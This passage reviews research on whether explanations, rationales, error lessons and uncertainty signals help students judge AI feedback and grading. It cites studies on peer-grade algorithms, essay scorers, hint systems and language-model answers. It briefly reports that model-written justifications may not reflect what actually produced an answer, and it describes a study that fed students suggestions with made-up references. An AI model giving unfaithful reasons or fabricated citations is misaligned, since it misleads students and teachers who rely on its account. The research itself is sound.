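Longer experience may make trust more selective. In *Writing With Machines and Peers*, Zhu, Wang and Searsmith (2025) followed ten graduate students who wrote a literature review over eight weeks, with feedback from an AI reviewer and from classmates. The students reported becoming more confident in working with the AI and more aware of its limits. They used it mainly to meet the rubric and fix surface problems, and relied on classmates for ideas and a sense of what mattered in their field. The pattern is promising, but the students were a small group of volunteers on an educational technology course, and the study did not track their trust before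 and after a known error.

Even studies that follow many students over time can miss changes in trust. Sun (2026), in *The dynamic relationships among AI-assisted formative assessment in music teaching*, surveyed 420 music students three times in a semester about software that checked their pitch and timing. The survey asked about trust only in the first round, two weeks into the semester, so it could not show whether a bad experience lowered trust or whether trust later returned.

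Students who stop reading AI comments don't see the good ones, which makes it harder for them to regain confidence in the feedback. Even those who keep reading may not find out that a comment they rejected was right, especially if they are revising an essay and get only a final grade.

Trust should not always return to its earlier level, either. In the Hong Kong system that Lo and colleagues studied, most comments on referencing were wrong, but few of the others were. A student would have been right to stop trusting the comments on referencing but still consider the others. Dismissing all the comments after a few bad ones on referencing would have meant losing a good deal of accurate feedback.

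## Whether explanations raise students' trust

Some students distrust AI feedback because they can't see how the system arrived at it. Most of the undergraduates in *When Do Undergraduate Students Prefer AI?* (2026) wanted to know how an AI grader produced its scores and to get reasons based on the rubric. They also liked being able to ask follow-up questions. But students who want an explanation may not trust the feedback more after reading it. Experiments on this have had mixed results, partly because researchers use the word "explanation" for several different things.

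### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose the essay on free buses contains the sentence "Free travel cut car journeys by a fifth", and the AI comments, "This claim needs a source." The table shows three explanations the AI could give for that comment.

| Kind | What the student might read |
|---|---|
| System explanation | "A language model compares each draft with the course's marking criteria. In tests, it agreed with experienced teachers 85% of the time." |
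| Rationale | "Criterion 3 asks for evidence for factual claims. Your third sentence gives a figure for car journeys, and nothing in the paragraph shows where it came from." |
| Teaching of the concept | "Readers can't judge a figure unless they know who measured it and how. A source lets them find out." |

A system explanation describes how the AI produces its comments in general. It may persuade students to take the comments seriously, but it doesn't help them judge a particular comment. A rationale gives the reason for a single comment, so the student can check it. For example, if a comment marks a claim as unsourced but the next sentence names the town's transport report, the student can see that the AI overlooked it. A general lesson about sources is ordinary teaching and is sound even if the comment is mistaken. A student could learn from it without trusting the AI any more than before.

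Most experiments on students' trust in automated grading have tested explanations of the grading system. They show whether these explanations improve students' opinion of the grader, but they provide much less evidence on whether a good reason makes a particular comment more convincing.

### Explaining a disappointing grade

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) reports an influential early experiment on an algorithm that combined the grades students gave one another's work. It also describes a university class in which some students complained that their teaching assistant marked more harshly than other assistants did. They were satisfied when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, but were upset again when they saw their original and adjusted grades side by side.

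Kizilcec recreated these three stages in an online course on the Coursera platform, where certificates depended on grades from other students. The course used an algorithm to correct for graders who were too harsh, too generous or inaccurate. After grading their own essays, 103 students saw their final grade with one of three amounts of information, chosen at random:

- 39 students saw the grade and a statement that it came from their peers.
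- 34 also read that the algorithm had adjusted it for the peers' bias and accuracy, with a short description of the statistical procedure.
- 30 read the same description and saw each peer's original grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

On the same page, students rated how well they understood the calculation of their grade, how fair and how accurate the grading was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade them fairly. Kizilcec averaged the four ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6, and counted students as disappointed if the grade they had given themselves was more than 2 points above the one they received.

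| What students saw | Trust of disappointed students | Trust of other students |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among students who saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system much less than the others did. Disappointment made no difference among students who had also read about the procedure, but the gap returned among those who saw the original grades as well. Trust also fell as disappointment grew among students who saw only the grade (a correlation of −0.59) and among those who saw everything (−0.55), but not among those who saw just the grade and the procedure.

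Kizilcec's explanation is that people examine a procedure closely when its result surprises them, and can accept a bad result if the procedure seems fair. If so, seeing the original grades may have confused students or drawn their attention back to the result. Students who saw the grades reported understanding the system less well than those who read only about the procedure, which is some evidence of confusion.

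These conclusions rest on very few people. Kizilcec does not report how many students were disappointed, but the published test statistics imply about 20 of those who saw only the grade and about 15 of those who saw everything. Compared with students who saw only the grade, those who read about the procedure reported trust 0.70 points higher if they were disappointed and 0.48 points lower if they were not. Both differences narrowed the gap between disappointed students and the others. Kizilcec treats the 0.48-point difference as chance variation, which is reasonable, but in groups this small, chance could also account for part of the 0.70-point difference.

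The effect is harder to interpret because one of the four questions in the trust score was about how well students understood the calculation. Describing the calculation should raise students' ratings on that question even if they still think the grade is unfair.

Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust and Motivation*, tested two explanations of software that marks essays. They based the explanations on published design guidelines and on what students said they needed to know. One explained in full how the system worked, and the other stated how accurate it was. Neither changed students' trust or motivation compared with no explanation. The grade had a large influence, especially its difference from the grade students had estimated for themselves.

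This study and Kizilcec's have much in common, although this one seems not to confirm Kizilcec's result. Kizilcec also found no significant effect of the explanations on students as a whole, because only those disappointed by their grade benefited. In both studies, trust depended heavily on whether students got the grade they expected. It remains unclear whether an explanation can reduce the effect of a disappointing grade on trust, and a sample of 103 divided into six groups is too small to settle the question.

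A gap between the grade a student expected and the one they received is also poor evidence about the grader. An accurate mark will disappoint a student who overrates a weak essay, and if that student then distrusts the grader, an explanation that restores their trust helps them. But a student whose strong essay got an unfairly low mark has good reason to distrust the grader, and the same explanation would remove that distrust.

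### Accuracy figures and technical explanations

Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, ran a randomised trial of explaining an AI grading system to students. Students on an introductory computing course described code in plain English, as in the Illinois studies, and the language model GPT-4 marked their answers and suggested improvements. The 74 students in the control group knew only that an AI was grading them.

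The other 81 first read that staff had checked the grader against real students' answers, that it judged overall meaning instead of looking for keywords, and that it was about as accurate as human graders. The students also read that it was occasionally wrong, and that they could try rewording an answer it rejected. They then took a short quiz on what they had read. Each exercise also showed how many student answers the researchers had tested the grader on, and how accurate it had been.

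Afterwards, students rated their agreement with statements about the grader on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Statement, shortened | With explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| The feedback helped me improve my answers | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| I am satisfied with the grader | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| I would like it to help me prepare for exams | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| I would like it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 |

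Only the difference in perceived accuracy was statistically significant. The students given the explanation had just read that the grader was about as accurate as a person and had answered a question about it, so their higher ratings may partly repeat what they had read. Orgill and colleagues compared nine ratings, so one significant difference is weaker evidence than it would be alone. They did not check whether the higher ratings were closer to the grader's actual accuracy.

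The explanation made little difference to students' main complaint, that the grader was too strict. Among students who answered a question about bad experiences, 26% of those with the explanation made this complaint, compared with 30% of those without it. Both groups were fairly positive overall, which left less for an explanation to improve. Orgill and colleagues suggest that students on this course may have been relaxed about automated marking because they were used to it and could appeal to staff.

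A more technical approach is to show what influenced a score. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) estimates how much each word or feature of a text pushed its score up or down. Researchers applied it to automated marking before chatbots became common. *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring* (2020) used it to list the features that mattered most across all essays and those that mattered for one particular essay.

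*The Effects of SHAP Mechanism Disclosure on Trust in LLM Scoring*, presented at a conference in April 2026, found that disclosing the SHAP mechanism significantly raised learners' subjective trust in essay scores from a language model. The effect did not depend on their computational thinking, roughly the ability to break a problem into steps that a computer could carry out. Learners with a middling level of this ability trusted the scores most, with or without the disclosure. The result shows that a technical explanation can raise trust, whereas Conijn and colleagues found no effect with a plain text. But the study measured how learners felt about the scores, and learners can feel reassured by a method without being able to use it to check a mark.

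A list of influential features is also a poor substitute for a teacher's reasons. For the essay on buses, SHAP might show that long sentences raised the score and repeating the word "buses" lowered it. The student would learn what affected the score but not whether those features should count, and might write longer sentences to gain marks. *Through the Sentence Lens* (2026) criticises explanations based on feature importance as either counterintuitive or too complex for classrooms. It scores essays sentence by sentence instead, which at least directs students to a passage they can reread.

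Language models can also write out reasons for their marks. A project described in Utrecht University's *Automated scoring systems for open-ended questions in Dutch education* used SHAP for models it had trained to mark exam answers, and asked GPT-4 for written justifications. The written justifications are much easier to read than SHAP output, but they may not give the real basis for the mark. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites work by Turpin, which found that the step-by-step reasoning language models wrote before answering did not always reflect what had led to the answer. A student can still check a written justification against the essay, but a convincing one is not evidence that the model marked carefully.

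There is little evidence on whether written explanations raise students' trust. In *CoTAL* (2025), a class of 23 students looked at GPT-4's scores for their science answers, each with an explanation. Of these, 65% were confident that a language model would grade future assignments accurately, and several praised the explanations. Four could not name anything the system had done well. Every student received explanations, so the study cannot show how confident they would have been with scores alone. In *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, Keulemans, Meller and colleagues note that little research has studied how users respond to explanations when generative AI scores essays.

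Presentation may matter as much as content. Hartmann and Hobert (2023), in *Explain AI-Based Essay Scorings without XAI*, showed AI essay scores to 245 students at a German university in different designs. Visual elements made the scores easier for students to understand, and so to trust, even when those elements conveyed little information. Adding details about how the AI scored essays to the visual elements risked overloading students. This fits Kizilcec's finding that more information can undo the benefit of a short explanation. The results also mean that a good layout can make a score more credible without making it more accurate.

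### Explaining hints and recommendations

A system can also explain the help it gives students while they work. Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, studied a program that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, which involve finding values that satisfy a set of rules. The program tracks how students use it and offers hints, such as advice to use the reset button less. The researchers added a button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?", which opened up to six pages explaining why the program had predicted that the student would learn little and how it had chosen the hint. These pages both justified the hint and explained the system.

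The researchers compared 24 students who opened the explanations with 17 who had none available. Those who opened them trusted the program more to give appropriate hints, found the hints more helpful and were keener to have them again. However, they did not report a significantly better understanding of why they had received the hints. They also learned no more, achieving on average 49% of the possible improvement between the two tests, against 45% for the others.

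The trust result is weaker than it looks, because the comparison left out six students who had access to the explanations but never opened them. Some of the six thought the hints were clear enough, but others did not want hints at all. One had not found the hint useful and expected the explanation to be no better. The group without explanations probably included students with the same opinion, and the comparison kept their ratings. Removing sceptics from only one group would make explanations appear to raise trust even if they had no effect.

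A follow-up study, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024), had nearly the opposite outcome. It recruited students who scored low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of demanding thought. The earlier study had suggested that less conscientious students learned more with explanations, and that students who did not enjoy demanding thought paid less attention to them. In the new study, 20 students automatically saw the first page of the explanation beside each hint. Another 16 had to click to see it, and only 7 did.

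Students who saw the explanation page automatically spent an average of 34 seconds per hint looking at explanations, compared with 7 seconds for the other students. They reported a better general understanding of why they got hints, and they achieved 70% of the possible improvement, compared with 20% for the others. But Bahel and colleagues report no significant increase in trust.

Such a large difference in learning needs to be replicated with more students. The 20% is also surprisingly low, since students without explanations achieved 45% in the earlier study, although that group included a wider range of personalities. Still, the two experiments suggest that trust is not a reliable sign that an explanation works, because explanations went with higher trust but no extra learning in one, and with much more learning but no clear rise in trust in the other.

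An explanation may influence students without telling them anything. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert (2022) tested this with 37 students aged 13 to 18 on a website that recommended maths exercises. Twelve students got a real explanation. They read that the exercise matched their level and that they would probably need one or two attempts, and they saw a chart of how many attempts similar students had needed. Another 12 got a placebo and read only that the website's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The other 13 got no explanation.

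After five exercises, students answered a questionnaire about trust. Ooge and colleagues combined ratings of the website's competence, goodwill and honesty with ratings of its transparency and students' intention to return. On this combined measure, real explanations produced significantly more trust than the placebo or no explanation. Students' answers to a single direct question about whether they trusted the recommendations did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

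The combined measure favors explanations partly because it counts transparency as part of trust, and transparency ratings improved the most when students got the real explanation rather than none. Competence ratings also rose. But answers to the direct question about trust had almost no correlation with perceived transparency (0.16) and a strong one with perceived competence (0.68). These students seem to have based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the website was.

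The placebo explanation did not significantly raise trust on any measure. Several students noticed that it was empty, though one wrote, "the algorithm recommends the next exercise thus I trust the algorithm." But students who saw either the placebo or the real explanation accepted more recommendations than students who saw none. This result is tentative because each group had only about a dozen students. If it holds up, a sentence with no information can change what students do without much changing the trust they report.

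### When trust rises, and whether it should

Outside education, explanations also seem modestly linked to trust. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies, mostly of AI that does not generate text, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. That corresponds to about 4% of the variation in trust.

The student experiments suggest that an explanation is most likely to raise trust when it addresses a complaint students already have, such as an unexpectedly low grade. The explanation also has to be simple enough to follow, and students have to read it. Most of Bahel and colleagues' students did not when they had to click to see it. Reassuring content probably helps too. Kizilcec's students read that the algorithm corrected for unfair graders, and Orgill and colleagues' students read that GPT-4 was about as accurate as a person. Neither experiment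 included an explanation that gave students reason to trust the system less.

Atf and Lewis use Dwyer's distinction between "trust enforcement", which means presenting selected information to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which means giving people everything relevant and letting them decide. Kizilcec's explanation was defensible because the procedure deserved some trust, since earlier research had found that such adjustments made peer grades about 30% more accurate. But students could not confirm this from the explanation. The same wording would probably have reassured them about an algorithm that made grades less accurate. People sometimes accept wrong advice more readily when it comes with an explanation.

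The same rise in trust can help or harm students, depending on how accurate the feedback is. In the Hong Kong feedback system, 29 of the 37 comments on referencing were wrong, compared with 17 of the 296 comments on everything else. If a reassuring explanation led students to accept 80% of all comments instead of 60%, they would act on about two more correct comments and six more wrong ones on referencing. On everything else, they would act on about 56 more correct comments and three more wrong ones.

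An honest explanation of that system would include a warning that its comments on referencing were usually wrong. Students who believed the warning would make better decisions, but their overall trust in the system, as measured by a questionnaire, might stay the same or even fall.

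## Whether explanations help students tell good feedback from bad

In the earlier example of an AI that makes 20 comments on an essay, Student B accepted 9 of the 15 right comments and 1 of the 5 wrong ones. Suppose the AI now gives a rationale for each comment, and B accepts 12 right comments and 2 wrong ones. B's correct decisions rise from 13 to 15 (12 acceptances and 3 rejections), and B probably trusts the AI more. But B's acceptance rate has risen by 20 percentage points for both right comments (from 60% to 80%) and wrong ones (from 20% to 40%), so B has become more willing to accept comments but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

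B made more correct decisions only because most of the comments were right. If 5 had been right and 15 wrong, the same change in acceptance rates would have cut B's correct decisions from 15 to 13. Rationales improve B's judgement only if they widen the gap between B's acceptance rates for right and wrong comments, for instance by leading B to accept 12 right comments and no wrong ones.

Most experiments on this question have studied adults making decisions with AI advice, and many predate current language models. Their results differ on whether explanations help, but the differences follow a pattern that is useful for feedback on student work.

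### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right, about the same as people working alone. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that had influenced the AI. For the LSAT, it was a sentence or two giving reasons for the AI's answer.

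Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any task. With beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the recommended answer. Explaining the AI's answer tended to help when the AI was right. When it was wrong, explanations lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and the LSAT but raised it by about 5% on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to recognise, so participants may have learned to be wary of it.

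The LSAT task is the closest of the three to feedback on an essay. The researchers took arguments for the right answers from a preparation book, then wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and length. A student reading a language model's feedback is in a similar position, because the model's rationale for a mistaken comment is usually as fluent as its rationale for a sound one.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure of its first. People then agreed less often with the AI's recommendations in these cases, but their final answers were no more accurate.

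### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people decide, often without thinking about it, whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance only when they make checking much easier.

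In five experiments, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit in small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side. Checking a path through a small maze takes about as long as solving the maze, while following a path through a huge one saves a long search.

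The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong exits than with a highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it went through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw that version, so this result doesn't show that over-reliance can disappear. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of 1 cent, which suggests that they check more when being right matters to them.

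These results are compatible with those of Bansal and colleagues. Highlighted words in a beer review save little work, because a reader still has to read the rest to know whether the reviewer liked the beer. But explanations were also more likely to help with mazes because every explanation of a wrong answer contained a visible error, and anyone can recognise a wall. A language model can give a rationale for a wrong comment that contains no obvious error, and a student may not know the rule that the rationale breaks.

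In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) propose a general theory that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. They list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them, explanations clearly helped people and AI do better together than either did alone, and in all five the explanation made the answer checkable. They classified the explanations after the results were known, so the list illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

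Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer makes some answers easier to check than others. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights some praise, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Comments on essays differ in the same way. A student can check "This claim needs a source" by reading one paragraph, but has to weigh the whole essay to check "Your argument is one-sided."

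Even a good check may expose a flaw in an AI's explanation without showing whether its conclusion is wrong. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the route is wrong, but another route may lead to the same exit. An AI may also be right that an essay has an unsupported claim but quote the wrong sentence. A student who dismisses the comment because of the bad quotation misses a real problem in the essay.

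### Answers and sources from language models

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations of the kind chatbots now give by default. The researchers asked 308 American adults factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each person saw answers from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and made half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

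| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | +5 points |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | +3 points |

The gap starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Explanations alone raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The rise was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and that difference was significant. Sources helped people judge answers better than explanations did in this study, though people who had them still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

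Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. People said they would probably ask one about 65% of the wrong answers that had no explanation or sources, compared with 28% of those that had an explanation. A student who reads a satisfying explanation may likewise not ask the question that would have exposed the mistake.

Three of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance on particular questions, so other features of those questions may account for some of the difference.

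Sources can help only if people look at them or notice that they are missing. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. The people who looked may have been more careful anyway, and they spent about twice as long on each question. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of links from a chatbot.

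The eight graduate students whom Pal and colleagues interviewed said that citations would make them less hesitant to trust AI. The study did not measure whether students' trust was well calibrated, although its subtitle refers to calibrating student trust. Students compared right and wrong explanations, sometimes with the "human" and "AI" labels swapped, but the paper reports themes from the interviews and not how often students chose correctly. The interviews are evidence that students value citations, but Kim and colleagues' experiment is a reason to doubt that most would open them.

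*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's reasoning helps people judge its answers to competition mathematics problems. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and reading judged some answers without the model's reasoning and others with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. The study is small, and these students were already good at judging the answers, so the reasoning had little to add.

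Zhu and colleagues also propose a measure of how well reasoning exposes errors. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether people judge it correctly without the reasoning. They then calculate how often people judge correctly with the reasoning in each group, and average the four rates. Someone who accepts everything scores 0.5 however accurate the model is, so the AI's good record would not raise the score of Student A, who accepted all 20 comments.

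Zhu and colleagues applied this measure to seven models, using other language models as judges. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because their reasoning for wrong answers was harder to recognize as wrong. AI judges are an imperfect substitute for students, although they agreed moderately well with the undergraduates. If the result holds for people, students will find mistakes in a better model's feedback harder to spot, though there will be fewer of them.

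Rewriting the reasoning in a different style did not help, but two methods that added information did. One compared the model's solution with its other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies, and the other added an external fact-check. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that sources help, since in each case the reader can compare the answer with something other than the model's own account of it.

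### Judging before accepting

Another approach is to change what people do before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people, who looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. An AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others answered first and could then change their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

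When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its advice straight away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the other three groups combined. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 56% and 57% respectively. These averages imply that the designs used with the other three groups also reduced acceptance of correct advice, but only from about 72% to 67%. By this rough calculation, the gap between accepting correct and wrong advice widened from 8 percentage points to 19.

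Wrong advice still made people much less accurate. On questions the AI got wrong, people in the three groups chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs, so their experiment does not show that answering first works better than a short wait. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, the designs clearly reduced errors from wrong advice only among people who enjoy thinking hard.

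The case for answering first is stronger in education than these results alone suggest. A student who marks their own draft against the criteria before opening the AI's comments can compare those comments with their own judgement, and has practised finding faults, which is part of what the assignment is meant to teach. In the fraction experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues, people who had to try each problem before seeing its solution did better when they later worked alone.

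*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on students. In a data science course at an American university, students spent 20 minutes writing a proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for revising it, four of which the researchers had designed to be bad. One cited an invented or misapplied theory with made-up references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an invalid conclusion from possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

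In the main comparison of 129 students, some only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down why. Requiring a reason reduced acceptance of bad suggestions from 65% to 41%, while acceptance of good ones was 81% without the requirement and 86% with it. The gap between the two rates grew from 16 points to 45. Unlike Student B in the opening example, the students who gave reasons became better at telling good suggestions from bad.

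Many of the students' reasons were superficial, and some showed that students lacked the knowledge to judge the suggestion. Having to give reasons may have helped by slowing students down or making them feel accountable, and the experiment cannot separate these effects from the value of reasoning. Half of the suggestions were bad, a much higher share than in most real feedback. Students who have to justify hundreds of decisions may also start writing empty reasons. Tao and colleagues measured decisions during one class activity, so it is unknown whether the students would later judge comments better without having to write reasons.

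### What makes a rationale checkable

Students often lack the knowledge they need to check feedback. Fok and Weld draw on older research by Laughlin and Adamopoulos about when groups adopt a member's correct solution. One condition is that the members who couldn't solve the problem themselves know enough to recognise a correct solution when they see it. A student who doesn't know what counts as a source can't confirm that one is missing, however clearly the AI explains why sources matter.

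Tutoring experience gives only partial protection against wrong AI feedback. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public judged examples of tutoring with help from an AI. When the AI gave a wrong label without an explanation, tutors got the answer wrong 66% of the time and members of the public 76%. When it gave written reasoning instead, the two groups did not differ significantly. Wrong suggestions misled people in every format, and highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect on over-reliance. Highlighting a passage is therefore not enough if readers can't tell what it should contain.

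These findings suggest that a rationale for a comment should include three things. The first is the exact passage, so that the student doesn't have to search for it. The second is the rubric line or rule that the passage supposedly breaks, in words the student understands, because a beginner may not know it. The third is a test that could show the comment is wrong without relying on the AI's opinion. The table contrasts such rationales with fluent ones that offer nothing to check. Its second row uses the earlier programming exercise of counting the numbers in a list that are greater than 10.

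| Comment | Fluent but uncheckable | Checkable |
|---|---|---|
| "This claim needs a source." | "Academic readers expect arguments to rest on a solid foundation of evidence, and this would make your case more convincing." | "Criterion 3 asks for a source for every figure. You write, 'Free travel cut car journeys by a fifth.' If that sentence or the next one names a source, ignore this comment." |
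| "Your code counts wrongly." | "The logic of your loop does not handle every case reliably." | "The task is to count numbers greater than 10. Run your code on the list 10, 12. The answer should be 1, but your code will give 2 if it also counts 10." |

The uncheckable rationale about sources would be just as true if the essay already had a source, so the student can't use it to tell whether the comment applies. With the checkable one, the student knows where to look and what would prove the AI wrong, but still has to find the source or repair the code. A rationale that included the finished correction would also be easy to check, but it would take away that practice.

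Feedback is easier to check in programming, because students can run the code. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* recommends giving students independent evidence, such as tests, documentation, and traces of what a program does at each step. It also recommends repeated practice with AI output that is right, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or right for the wrong reason. In essay writing, the nearest equivalents to this independent evidence are the original rubric, the course reading and the student's own draft. Students should check the rubric itself, since a language model can misquote it.

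Students can't decisively test some comments, such as a comment that a sentence is too casual. An honest explanation would quote the sentence and the criterion but present the comment as a judgement. The student could compare the sentence with examples of good work from the course.

A rationale also doesn't help students find faults that the AI missed, unless the AI justifies its praise as well. The physics students in Dey and colleagues' study saw a green tick beside an idea that was missing from their essay, and mostly left the essay unchanged. If the program had quoted the sentence it had matched to the idea, they could have seen that the idea wasn't there. None of the experiments described here compared checkable and uncheckable rationales for comments on students' own work, so the evidence for these features comes from other tasks.

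### Teaching students where an AI fails

If students can't check every comment, they might learn which kinds to distrust most. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, studied how to choose patterns in a model's errors and teach them to people. They consider a pattern worth teaching if its coverage and error ratio are both high enough. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within the pattern, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones.

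The Hong Kong feedback system that Lo and colleagues studied had a pattern of this kind. Of its 46 inaccurate comments, 29 were about referencing, a coverage of 63%. Only 8 comments on referencing were accurate, so the error ratio was 3.6 (29 ÷ 8). For all other comments together, it was 0.06. Stringham and colleagues treated patterns with a ratio of 0.5 or more as worth teaching, so the referencing pattern would qualify, and students could remember a rule like "check every comment about references".

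To test such teaching, Stringham and colleagues showed 20 people multiple-choice questions and asked whether they would use GPT-3.5, an old AI model, to answer each one. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, so they weren't typical learners.

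Teaching raised the accuracy of people's predictions from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but lowered it from 50% to 31% for statistics and from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios. People seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. A student who learns that an AI is bad at referencing might similarly start rejecting its sound comments about evidence.

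In an earlier experiment using the same questions and descriptions, Mozannar and colleagues found that teaching people about the model's failures did not make their final answers more accurate. Stringham and colleagues suggest that a person may correctly decide not to rely on the AI but be unable to answer the question alone. This is likely to be common among students, who often turn to AI because they are stuck.

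Evidence on more general lessons about AI is also mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. A 2025 study it cites found that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

Lessons about particular failures also go out of date. On one set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five skills on which GPT-3.5 failed often enough to be worth warning students about, but only one for the newer GPT-4o. A teacher would have to repeat the analysis whenever the software changed, or students would keep distrusting comments that had become reliable. Knowing how to check a reference list is useful whichever model wrote the comment.

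## Warnings, expressed uncertainty and shorter answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. Such a notice takes almost no effort to provide and, unlike a lesson about an AI's particular weaknesses, doesn't go out of date when the model changes. But it gives students much less information for judging feedback than a rationale does, because it doesn't indicate which comments may be wrong or why.

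Developers can express doubt about feedback in three ways. A general notice appears once or stays at the edge of the screen. Constant uncertainty means adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…" to every answer. Varying uncertainty appears only where an error is more likely, for example as a mark beside some comments.

Suppose again that an AI makes 20 comments on an essay, 15 right and 5 wrong, and that a student accepts 80% of each kind. A general warning or constant expressions of uncertainty make the student warier, and they accept only 60% of each kind. Now suppose instead that the AI marks six comments as doubtful, four of them wrong and two right, and that the student rejects those six and accepts the rest.

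| Signal | Right comments accepted | Wrong comments accepted | Gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 15 (80%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0 points | 13 |
| Same warning for every comment | 9 of 15 (60%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 points | 11 |
| Doubt marked on six comments | 13 of 15 (87%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 67 points | 17 |

Only the varying signal directly helps students tell right comments from wrong ones, because a uniform warning is the same for both. The varying signal works here because most of the marks fall on wrong comments, and marks placed at random would be no better than a uniform warning. A uniform warning can still help indirectly if it prompts students to check comments against their draft or a textbook, but they need the knowledge and time to do so.

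### Telling students that a tutor can make mistakes

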